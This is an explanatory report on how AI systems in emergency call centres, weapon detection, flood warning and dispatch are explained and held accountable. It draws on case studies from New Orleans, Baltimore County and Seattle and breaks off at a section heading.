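# Explaining and answering for the decisions of AI systems in public safety

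## What do AI systems decide in public safety, and what counts as explaining or answering for a decision?

Emergency call centres, police forces, fire services and emergency managers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming calls, spot weapons on camera, forecast floods and fires, and choose which crews to send where. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from many past examples, such as recorded calls or satellite pictures, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The output may be a line of text on a dispatcher's screen or an action, such as ending a phone call or sending a warning to every phone in a valley.

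When such an output does harm, people usually want to know why the system produced it, and they want somebody to answer for it. An agency can explain the output without anyone answering for it, or the reverse. The people and organizations involved have different roles. The operator is the person who receives the output and may act on it, such as a dispatcher or duty officer. The deployer is the agency that uses the system, and the vendor is the company that builds or sells it.

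### The main uses

Call-takers triage calls, or sort them by urgency, by asking questions and typing in the answers. AI triage uses the call audio, a machine transcript and the caller's location to assign a category or a priority. Related tools translate, or answer the non-emergency lines on which people report problems such as noisy neighbours. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software picks out keywords during calls to 911, the US emergency number, and alerts supervisors so they can listen live, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025). The best-known figures on these tools are about workload. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), a paper from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reports that non-emergency call volume fell by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California.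 The paper draws on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders. These figures don't show how many of the calls that never reached a person should have reached one.

Weapon detection software scans video from security cameras and sends an alert, typically a still picture with a box around the suspected gun. It can mistake other objects for guns. In Baltimore County in 2025, police handcuffed a teenager after a school's system flagged a bag of crisps. Gunshot detection software calculates where a bang began from the slightly different times at which it reaches several microphones. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, then labels the sound as gunfire, fireworks or something else. The police receive a time and a point on a map. According to CISA, some agencies run gunshot detection and licence plate cameras in the same areas, so an alert about a noise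 can come with pictures of passing cars.

Forecasting systems use weather observations, river levels, satellite images and records of past disasters to produce a probability, a predicted water level or a map of the area at risk. Wildfire sensors can also notify 911 staff directly of a possible fire and send them thermal images. Warning the public is a separate step, which an emergency manager may carry out or delegate to software. Forecasts have the advantage that people can check them against what happens, such as whether a river rises. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by European science academies for the European Commission, contrasts this with questions about human behaviour or vulnerability, which have no such plain test. However, a flood model that performs well in one river basin may fail in another because the hydrology,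 sensors or historical data differ.

Dispatch software uses vehicle positions, open incidents and road conditions to suggest which unit to send or where idle ambulances should wait. Among decisions on a longer timescale, SAPEA lists which evacuation routes to use, where to place stockpiles and shelters, and when to remove debris. Image-recognition software can mark flames or damaged buildings in drone pictures, but the pictures often give only indirect evidence of what a commander needs to know. In SAPEA's example, a drone filming a wildfire can show how big it is and where it is heading, but the pictures don't give the amount of fine smoke particles blowing towards nearby homes.

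### How much the system does by itself

The same software can be used in very different working arrangements. A four-step scale sorts these arrangements by what is left for a person to do.

- The system informs. It puts out information and proposes nothing. Long Beach, California, receives about 600,000 emergency calls a year, and national standards ask it to review at least 2% of them for quality, or 12,000 calls. Supervisors did this by hand until the city turned to AI for the job, as Buono (2026), in *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls*, reported.
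- The system recommends. Call triage belongs here when the call-taker sees a suggested priority and is free to choose another. An NTIA fact sheet puts AI in this role, as a "decision-support tool".
- The system acts unless stopped. A drone that launches on a gunshot alert, while a pilot has a few seconds to cancel, would be an example. The idea is older than AI: some fire alarm panels give staff a short time to investigate a detector's signal, and sound the general alarm if nobody intervenes.
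- The system acts alone. In New Orleans, software screens some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when human call-takers are unavailable, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

An advisory system only informs or recommends, and a person makes the decision. A system that acts alone, or acts unless someone stops it, takes autonomous actions, which are steps that affect the world without a person approving each one. Someone still approved the general arrangement, and that matters a lot when assigning blame.

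The scale describes how a system is meant to be used, but practice can differ. In New Orleans, whether a person or a machine handles a given crash call depends partly on how busy the night is. An advisory system can also come close to acting alone without anyone planning it, because a dispatcher with forty seconds and no means of checking its advice may just accept it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. A missing alert is easy to overlook because when a triage tool fails to flag a cardiac arrest, nothing on the screen prompts the dispatcher to question the result.

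### How common the systems are

The most recent count covers only emergency call centres. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on December 4, 2026 that 42% of 911 centres were "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, but this figure does not separate centres using AI from those only testing or considering it. It comes from a survey answered by 740 emergency communications professionals, which Carey calls *State of AI in Public Safety*. The respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

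The 42% combines very different centres. One may have relied on a system every night for two years, another may be testing a tool on a single phone line, and a third may only have sat through sales presentations. Without a breakdown, 42% is best read as an upper limit on live use among the respondents' centres, and live use could be far lower. It is also a little unclear how many centres the figure covers, because several of the 740 professionals may work at the same one. The figure also doesn't separate centres that use software to transcribe calls from those that let it answer them, which gives the software far more autonomy.

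The survey appears to be the work of APCO International, a professional association for public safety communications, and RapidSOS, a technology company. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) attributes to them a survey released in the same week with the same priority tasks, so it is very probably the same one. If so, the gap between 42% and two-thirds comes from counting centres that are "exploring" AI, roughly another quarter of the sample. Both organisations have a stake in the result. RapidSOS sells AI to 911 centres, and a company announcement in Public Works (2026) offered its HARMONY AI product through AT&T's existing state contracts. APCO runs a joint programme with iCERT, an industry council, announced in APCO International's *APCO and iCERT Come Together to Promote AI in Emergency Response*. These interests don't make the numbers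 wrong, but they are a reason to want the breakdown before relying on them.

An earlier survey, reported in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, gives some idea of how centres use AI. Among those that had already adopted it, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation. Automated triage and virtual assistants, which come closest to making decisions, were the least common of these uses, with 10% of centres piloting one or the other. SAPEA makes a similar distinction for crisis management as a whole, classing satellite image analysis and weather forecasting as established and AI agents that support decisions as experimental.

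### Explaining an output

Suppose a call centre gave each patient two points for chest pain, two for shortness of breath and one for being over 65, and sent an advanced crew if the total was three or more. A call-taker could apply this rule on paper. The rule is an interpretable model, which is a model simple enough for its intended user to follow directly.

A neural network could replace the rule, turning the sound of the call into a score through millions of multiplications. Nobody in the room could follow how it got from the call to the score, so it would be a black box to them. The term describes a relation between a system and particular people, and complexity is only one possible cause. The three-line scoring rule would also be a black box to the call-taker if the vendor kept it secret.

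A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One such method deletes words from the call transcript one at a time, runs the model again after each deletion, and records how much the score changes. The results might show that "chest" and "arm" mattered most. This explanation is evidence about the model and may be wrong, so it needs to be judged on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the output. The scoring rule avoids this problem because the rule itself is the explanation.

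Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why a particular call got a low priority. A global explanation covers how the model behaves across all its inputs, such as which symptoms generally raise the score. The two are easy to confuse. In the invented rule, age carries the least weight, and a fair global summary would call it a minor factor. Yet for a 70-year-old with chest pain and normal breathing, age determines whether an advanced crew is sent, since a 60-year-old with the same symptoms scores two points and doesn't get one. The patient's family would want the local explanation, while a fire chief deciding whether to buy the system would have more use for the global one.

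SAPEA defines explainable AI as techniques meant to let humans understand the factors behind a suggestion or decision. Transparency means disclosing facts about the system: that it exists, who built it, what data went into it and how often it errs. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). This was a failure of transparency, and would have been even if the software had explained each output perfectly. Conversely, an agency could publish every line of code and every number inside a neural network without helping a caller understand why the ambulance came late.

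Error rates are among the most useful facts an agency can disclose. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If 20 of 1,000 calls are cardiac arrests, a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 18 of the arrests and misses two. It also flags 5% of the other 980 calls, or 49 false alarms. Although both rates are high, only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are real arrests, because arrests are rare among calls. A vendor that quotes only one rate tells the buyer very little, because a system that flagged every call would have a sensitivity of 100%.

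### Answering for a decision

In ordinary speech, accountability can mean almost anything good in government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a city council, an inspectorate or a professional board. By this definition, an agency that publishes an annual report on its AI has been transparent, but it has not been accountable if no body can question it about the report or act on the answers.

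Here, explaining a decision means accounting to a forum for the conduct behind it: why the agency bought the system, why it let the system act without approval, and why the operator relied on it in that case. In explainable AI, by contrast, explaining an output means giving the factors that produced it. A dispatcher may be able to justify trusting a black box by pointing to good test results and a procedure that called for its use. An agency may be able to explain an output fully and still have no justification for using the system.

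Accountability in Bovens's sense also differs from causing harm, deserving blame and owing damages. Suppose a flood system sends no warning and a campsite is flooded. Investigators find that a river gauge had failed. The gauge is part of the cause, but it cannot be held accountable. Moral blame usually requires a person who knew or should have known about the gauge and could have done something. Legal liability depends on the jurisdiction. The county may owe damages even if none of its staff did anything blameworthy, or the law may shield it even if someone did. In any of these cases, the emergency manager can be accountable, because the county council can call the manager in and ask why the warnings for a whole valley depended on one gauge. The manager still has to answer even if the inquiry finds what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be blamed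 although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

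## What happened in New Orleans, Baltimore County and Seattle?

In New Orleans, an AI agent handles some emergency callers by itself. In Baltimore County, Maryland, software raises an alarm about a possible gun, and school staff decide whether to call the police. In Seattle, software only suggests that a dispatcher send a caller to a nurse. Each system has less autonomy than the one before, but the clearest harm occurred in Baltimore County, where the human reviewers had made the right decision.

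### New Orleans: duplicate crash calls

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD) answers both 911 and 311, the city's number for non-emergency requests. Its staff often faced sudden surges of calls. Carbyne, which provides its call-handling software, looked for the cause and found that a single rush-hour crash could bring in hundreds of calls, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Callers waited in one queue, so someone reporting a heart attack could wait behind everyone reporting the crash.

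Carbyne's answer was an AI agent, an automated voice that can hold a very short conversation. The dispatch system gives it the location of every open crash. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a set of questions and answers for the public, lists the conditions for its use: someone must already have reported a crash, responders must know about it, all operators must be busy, and the new call must come from within 200 metres of the crash. The agent then tells the caller that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location.

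- If the caller says yes, the agent replies that 911 knows about the accident. It asks callers who were in the crash, or who have more information, to stay on the line, and tells the others that they may hang up.
- If the caller says anything else, in any language, the call goes back into the queue for a human.

OPCD logs and records the call in either case, so detectives can still find a witness who hung up.

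This rule is unusually easy to explain, and a council member could follow it after reading one paragraph. The speech recognition is harder to inspect because it has to detect whether a frightened person on a noisy street said yes. OPCD has limited the damage from mistakes by sending calls to a human by default. The main remaining risk is that a caller wrongly says yes. A driver who sees a second collision a block from the first might say yes and hang up, and nobody would know to send help.

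The sources disagree about one of the conditions under which the agent answers calls. According to a Times-Picayune report carried by Government Technology, it answers anyone who calls from within 200 metres of a live crash, whether or not an operator is free. In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, OPCD's director, Fasold, says it answers these calls only when all call-takers are busy, as do the agency's questions and answers. The agent would delay help for a caller with a heart attack if an operator were free, but the caller would lose almost nothing if every operator were busy, because they would be waiting anyway. OPCD runs the system and describes it in more detail, so it is probably right about the current settings.

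It is less clear what the settings were on January 1, 2025, when a man drove a pickup truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. Karl Fasold told the Times-Picayune that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human. For roughly 20 seconds, the system listed the incident as a hit-and-run crash. The agent's role is hard to reconcile with the published conditions, because the first calls about an attack can't be duplicates of earlier calls about it. Either another crash had been reported within 200 metres, or the conditions were looser then. The hit-and-run label is also puzzling, because in the published procedure the agent asks one question and doesn't classify anything. A call-taker or the dispatch software may have supplied the label.

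Twenty seconds is short, and Government Technology reports no effect on the response. Fasold also said that the agent will never handle real emergency calls, but nobody can promise that, because the software selects callers by their location and learns why they are calling only by asking them.

OPCD's own statements differ on when this began. The questions and answers give autumn 2023, but Fasold's statement, issued in response to the same article, refers to "the past two years", which would mean 2024. Government Technology also gives 2023, so the earlier date is more likely. The publication adds that OPCD does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to an AI system, although the voice is obviously not human.

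The tool drew wider public attention because of a mistaken news report. On August 6, 2026, the Shreveport Times ran the headline "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human." The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions before the Shreveport Times corrected its story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*. ComplianceHub (2026) noted that some of the coverage presented the tool as new. The agency had been using it for almost three years. Worried residents called city council members and the mayor's office, who asked Fasold's team for an explanation.

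Fasold estimates that the agent saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, at an agency about 40% short of full staffing. OPCD says that its compliance team has "heavily audited" the tool, but neither of its August statements includes an error rate. The most useful figure would be the share of callers who said yes and hung up even though they had something else to report.

### Baltimore County: a cancelled alert

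Baltimore County Public Schools brought in Omnilert, a weapon detection system, in 2023 and had it running in all its schools by the spring of 2024. The software searches images from about 7,000 existing cameras. With that many cameras, false alarms are unavoidable, and even one per camera per year would give staff about 19 a day. Trained safety staff therefore review every alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen.

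On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a bag of crisps. The East County Times article *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* includes a joint statement by the schools and the county police describing the next 19 minutes.

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issues an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** The school system's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a Maryland safe schools facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it.
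- **7:17 p.m.** The principal, Kate Smith, reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen said about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he told a local television station, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. The officers searched him and found the crisp packet.

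The reviewers had known for 11 minutes that there was no gun when Smith, the principal, raised the alarm. One of them worked with the county police, yet the precinct still sent officers. The school system sent Omnilert alerts to administrators, including Smith, "for awareness purposes". It sent cancellations the same way, but a school spokesperson said Smith did not immediately realise that this alert had been cancelled. The published accounts don't include what she told the resource officer, or what he told the precinct. The responding officers were acting on a report of an armed person, and nothing in the timeline suggests they knew that the report began with an automated alert or that three people had dismissed it.

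Omnilert expressed regret but maintained "the process functioned as intended", and the school system also said the technology had worked. They reason that the software is meant to spot possible guns and quickly alert people who can judge whether they are real. A detector that never reacted to a crisp packet would probably miss some real guns. In this case, people with the authority to cancel the alert did so within about two minutes.

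This is a reasonable defence of the detector and the central review, but it doesn't cover the decision to send unreviewed alerts to principals, who had no formal part in judging them. A principal who receives a message about a gun at her school is likely to act on it. The school district in Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert too, but sends possible weapon alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. Stoddard said the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents when flagged children turned out to be playing with toy weapons, so he presumably doesn't count those.

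Omnilert spokesperson Blake Mitchell told the Banner that the company's monitoring team had looked at the image first, judged that it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the schools. The joint statement does not mention this step. If Mitchell's account is right, Omnilert's team confirmed the software's mistake and another group corrected it before the principal's phone call.

Mitchell attributed the error to the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said the object still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who said police had shown him the picture, thought it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert would not release the image, citing its privacy policy, so the public can't judge who is right. Mitchell's explanation describes what a person sees in the picture, but the detector may have reacted to something else. Even if the picture were public, checking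 whether the explanation matches what the detector did would require tests on the model itself.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether racial bias had played a part. The school system replied that all alerts "are based on objects, not individuals". Even if the software looks only for objects, it could still make more mistakes when certain people are holding them. Comparing false alarms across groups of students would address the question more directly.

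The school system also changed its account of the principal's conduct. Its spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, first said Smith had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer. Later that week, Onijala said administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff. The change shifted some of the blame to Smith from a protocol that let a cancelled alert reach the police.

The remedy fit the later account of the incident. Two county councilmen, Izzy Patoka and Julian Jones, had called for a review. The following week, after going through the incident with the schools and the police, Jones commended both in a statement that the school system itself emailed out, according to a second report in The Baltimore Banner. They agreed that staff should have annual retraining, that administrators with concerns would contact the central safety office, and that the police would remind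 resource officers of their after-hours procedures. None of the listed measures changes who receives alerts. The $2.6 million contract with Omnilert runs until 2027.

This case involved some accountability by Bovens's definition, since elected officials asked questions and the agencies explained themselves. The schools had also told the public about Omnilert beforehand and warned students not to bring lookalike weapons. But the agencies did much of their explaining in private, and the police still maintained that officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. Although Davis had asked for people to be held accountable, the published outcome was training and counselling.

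### Seattle: prompts towards a nurse line

Seattle's software has the least autonomy of the three systems, and its use is the hardest to assess from outside. It helps dispatchers decide which callers to send to a Texas nurse line run by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR). The Seattle Fire Department began using the line in 2022 to relieve its crews of minor cases. A nurse can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. The city normally penalises AMR for late ambulances, but Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from its time standards and stopped tracking them.

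The software, from the Copenhagen company Corti, analyses every 911 medical call as it happens and shows the dispatcher a pop-up message when the call seems suitable for the nurse line. Fire chief Harold Scoggins said that the messages depend on the caller's words, pace and tone. Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman (2026) that dispatchers can ignore the messages without penalty. Beekman's Seattle Times investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, brought the arrangement to wide attention.

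As the department describes them, the prompts only steer dispatchers away from sending an ambulance. A mistaken prompt can lead a dispatcher to withhold an ambulance from somebody who needs one, but if the software fails to prompt, the dispatcher handles the call as before. False positives are therefore the more dangerous error, so it is very important that dispatchers are free to disagree with the prompts.

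The department began working with Corti years before live prompts were introduced in December 2023. Corti used Seattle calls to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrest, which Danish researchers also tested, and signed a data-sharing agreement with the department in 2019. Lombard said the department at first used the AI only to check completed calls, because staff could review just a small share of them. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given dispatchers in cities like Seattle "real-time, data-driven support" since 2019. That is hard to reconcile with Lombard's account, unless it refers to other features of the call-taking software Corti built for the department.

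In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's government told the department that experimenting with AI on medical calls posed equity risks, according to *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a Seattle Times story carried by The Daily Chronicle. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but little was apparently done about them. Her memo mentioned bias related to accent, disability and race, as FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported. *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) makes a similar argument, that speech software works better for some people than others and tends to do best with calm speakers, which 911 callers often are not. Finding out whether Corti's prompts have this problem in Seattle would require error rates for different groups of callers.

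The department's published figures fall well short of that. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected this to 32%. If dispatchers had previously sent 1,000 callers a month, the two figures would differ by 180 callers a month.

Neither figure shows whether the additional callers belonged on the nurse line, or how often dispatchers follow the prompts. The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026) takes the 32% rise as a sign that dispatchers follow the prompts more often than not, but nobody has published how often the software suggested the nurse line, which is needed to support that conclusion. Suppose again that the rise meant 320 extra callers a month, all because of prompts. Dispatchers would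 have agreed 80% of the time if the software had suggested the nurse line for 400 callers who would otherwise have got an ambulance, but 10% of the time if it had suggested it for 3,200. An 80% rate might mean that the prompts were good or that dispatchers had stopped checking them.

Lombard said that the department introduced the prompts to help dispatchers identify nurse-line calls more consistently. The only result on that aim is unfavourable, as Sayre reported at a 2025 symposium that dispatchers still used the line at different rates. He nevertheless said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. Lombard said that the department had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving patient outcomes. The department was paying Corti about $260,000 a year at the time and could not provide a detailed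 account of the spending.

### Seattle's surveillance ordinance and impact assessment

Since 2017, Seattle has had a surveillance ordinance for examining technology like this. It covers technologies that observe or analyse individuals in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. A department must write a surveillance impact report on each technology, and the city council must approve the report before the city acquires it. The City Auditor checks every year whether departments are following the approved reports, except for police technology, which a separate inspector general reviews, according to the City of Seattle's own review of the ordinance.

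Corti's prompts never went through this process. "I don't know how you escape a surveillance review," Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman. The Next Web, citing GeekWire, reports that the department does not regard Corti as surveillance technology because it neither stores call audio nor identifies callers. GeekWire's article on the Seattle Times findings does not include this explanation, so it is uncertain whether the department ever gave it. The explanation would also need further explanation, because Corti has used Seattle calls to train the AI it provides to the department.

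Other fire department technology did go through the process. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022) examined the department's dispatch software for the City Auditor. That software recommends which units to send based on the caller's problem and location, so a system that advises dispatchers can still fall under the ordinance. The City of Seattle has also prepared a *Surveillance Impact Report* on the department's proposed use of drones. According to that report, the ordinance makes the city's executive responsible for the process that identifies which technologies the ordinance covers. This is a weak point because the council can hardly review a system that the executive has not brought to it.

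Corti's work in Seattle was partly public. The company advertised it, and *Harrell Pledges Seattle Will Be AI Leader, Plan Fuzzy on Details* (Sundberg, 2025) reports that the city's list of AI pilots named Corti in September 2025. The list gave the pilot's purposes as analysing audio from non-emergency calls and "Public Safety Triaging, Documentation, Quality Improvement & Training". It did not disclose that the software was prompting dispatchers on live emergency calls, and it classed the pilot as completed while this was happening. The department did not tell callers either. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out that people in a medical emergency have no alternative to 911.

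After the Seattle Times asked about public awareness, Lombard said that the department would be open about its use of AI from then on. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated August 31, covers only Corti Assistant, an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. The department was testing the app in a pilot of at least six months. The assessment does not cover the 911 prompts, so it is not the missing review.

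According to the assessment, crews tell patients about the transcription before they start, if the patient's condition allows, and don't use the app if the patient objects. They check the transcript, then the medical details that a language model extracts from it. The assessment also acknowledges that both transcription and extraction can introduce errors into a medical record. The department has published the note-taking app's purpose, risks and human checks, but nothing comparable for the software that helps decide whether to send an ambulance.

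### Pamela Hogan's case and the council hearing

On April 8, 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 about knee pain. The dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She called back several times and waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance, but never received care. Weeks later she was found dead in her home. Her estate sued the city and AMR.

Corti's live prompts began 20 months after Hogan's call, so they cannot have caused her transfer. Several accounts of the AI system also tell her story, and some readers have evidently treated the two as one case. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in a database of AI incidents, describes the AI's use since December 2023 as contributing to delayed responses and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". The entry gives the right starting date for the prompts but omits the date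 of Hogan's call, which would have exposed the mistake.

Her case is still relevant to the prompts because they send more people into the arrangement that failed her. The exemption from time standards remains in place. If a mistaken prompt led to a similar wait today, the city's own tracking would not record it. The lawsuit might have revealed more about how the nurse line works, but AMR settled in the summer of 2026, and legal experts said the confidential agreement limited what the public could learn, according to EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026).

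The city council's public safety committee questioned fire officials in September 2026. According to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), Scoggins stressed that the dispatcher, not the AI, decides whether to transfer a call, but he acknowledged that the department does not track the calls afterwards. "That (type of) call is up to AMR to track," he said. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, replied that residents mainly want to know whether help is coming and how soon. He wants the city to track these waits and to consider time limits, as some other cities with nurse lines do. That would require AMR's agreement, because the company signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked for it.

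Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program's effectiveness, but did not immediately give details. In November, after the 2019 memo came to light, experts called for the department to suspend the prompts until it completed a public evaluation. To find out whether the prompts are safe, evaluators would need to know what happened to callers after dispatchers transferred them. They would depend on whatever records AMR has kept for this information.

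## Why are the decisions hard to explain to emergency managers and the public?

Even if Omnilert had released its picture of Taki Allen's crisp packet, nobody could have told from it why the detector reacted. Such decisions are hard to explain partly because of how the systems work, and partly because the people asking want to know different things and have very different amounts of time.

### Secrecy, literacy and scale

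In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify people and things, such as spam filters and credit scores. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people lack the technical training to understand a system even when its owner discloses it. And the scale of learned models and the way they work can prevent even experts with full access from understanding them.

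Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and an agency can demand disclosure in a contract. Vendors sometimes have a decent reason to refuse, since somebody who knew which guns a weapon detector tends to miss could carry one past it. That reason doesn't apply to a flood forecast, because disclosing how the forecast works doesn't affect the river.

A vendor's disclosures do little good if nobody at the agency can understand them. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that judging the inputs and outputs of a large language model takes expertise in mathematics, statistics, computer science and the data concerned. Few emergency management agencies have staff with this expertise. More than half of local agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter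 have no dedicated staff, according to figures in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), a report for the policy organisation Aspen Digital.

Scale is the hardest of Burrell's obstacles to remove. One of her examples is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might say that a digit is a seven because it has a bar across the top and a diagonal stroke below. The network doesn't divide the task into parts like these, so an engineer who inspects it may find nothing that corresponds to the bar or the stroke.

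### From a river gauge to a phone

A hypothetical county runs a flood warning system for a small valley. At 3 a.m. the system takes in the last 24 hourly readings from two river gauges, four rain gauges and two soil moisture sensors, or 192 numbers. One rain gauge stopped reporting at midnight, so the software fills the gap with the average of the other three. Filling gaps is sensible, and Barr and colleagues suggest it for disasters, when sensors often break. But the filled-in numbers look like real readings. If the storm was centred on the broken gauge, the most important readings of the night are guesses, and unless the designers marked them, nobody who relies on the system's output will know.

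The neural network multiplies each of the 192 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. It does this 100 times with different weights, passes the 100 results through a second layer of 100 such sums, and combines those into a score. The network has about 29,300 weights, which is tiny by current standards. A training procedure, not a hydrologist, set the weights by adjusting them until the scores fitted the records of past floods.

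A hydrologist might explain the danger by pointing out that the ground was already soaked, so the rain ran straight into the river. The network may well have captured this pattern, but its effect is spread over thousands of weights. It also creates a problem for anyone who wants to divide the credit. Suppose engineers run the network on altered inputs:

| Inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Light rain, dry ground | 0.04 |
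| Heavy rain, dry ground | 0.08 |
| Light rain, soaked ground | 0.08 |
| Heavy rain, soaked ground | 0.34 |

Taking away the heavy rain lowers the score by 0.26, and so does taking away the soaked ground. The two drops add up to 0.52, although the score rose by only 0.30 in total. The rain's share of the warning therefore has no single correct value, and a method that gives one has adopted a convention for splitting the joint effect of the rain and the soaked ground.

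The system's designers intend a score of 0.34 to mean a 34% chance that the river will pass four metres at the town bridge by 6 a.m. That interpretation is justified only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that floods follow about 34 of every 100 such scores. Even then, the score doesn't show whether the night resembles many in the records, about a third of which ended in a flood, or resembles none of them and the network has extrapolated.

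The county sends a warning at 0.30 or above. The reasons for this threshold lie outside the network. If a warning causes disruption *C*, and prevents harm *L* when a flood comes, it is worth sending when the probability of a flood *p* satisfies *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. A threshold of 0.30 therefore implies that waking the valley is 30% as bad as the harm a warning would prevent. Somebody who thought the harm was ten times as bad as the disruption would have chosen 0.10, and would have woken people on many more nights. So a good part of the answer to "why did you wake us?" is a judgement about how much disruption is acceptable to prevent harm. The council may have debated it, or it may be a default setting that nobody in the county has discussed. Kuglitsch, Pelivan and colleagues (2024), in *Cultivating trust in AI for disaster management*, urge developers to make thresholds and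 uncertainties clear to users, which would at least show that there was a choice.

At 3:05, phones across the valley sound an alert telling people to move to higher ground. The message is the same whether the score was 0.34 or 0.95. The forecast was for the water level at one bridge, but the alert goes to an area that somebody drew on a map, possibly years earlier.

### Several vendors, and models that change

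Explaining the neural network would cover only one of these steps. The county may have bought the gauges, the forecasting model and the alerting software from three different companies. Each company can describe its own product, but none knows why the alert went out.

It can be hard to locate a failure even when one company owns every part of a system. Google's earthquake alert system pools motion readings from Android phones, uses an algorithm to detect earthquakes and sends alerts for those of magnitude 4.5 or more. When earthquakes struck near the border of Türkiye and Syria in February 2023, the alerts were reportedly patchy, even though the largest earthquakes were far above the threshold, the region had plenty of Android phones, and many of them were probably lying still because it was night. More than a year and a half later, Kuglitsch and colleagues could not tell from public information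 whether the fault lay in the training, the detection or the triggering of alerts. In 2025 Allen and colleagues, a team that included Google engineers, reported in *Science* that the system had badly underestimated the first earthquake's magnitude, so the threshold had worked as designed but with the wrong magnitude.

Future chains may be longer. Barr and colleagues sketch a system of AI agents that handles a request for water after an earthquake in eight steps, which include fetching data and calling other software. An agent that receives a plausible figure from another may not treat it as doubtful unless the designers made sure that the figure's uncertainty is passed on too.

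Models also change. Suppose the vendor retrains the flood model in spring, using the winter's data, and the same 192 numbers now give a score of 0.27. The new model may be better overall, but an investigator who runs January's readings through it will conclude that the county should never have received a warning. Duty officers may have learned over two winters that the model overestimates the flood risk from melting snow. If an update fixes the problem and nobody tells them, they will keep discounting its snowmelt warnings.

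### One alert, three people asking

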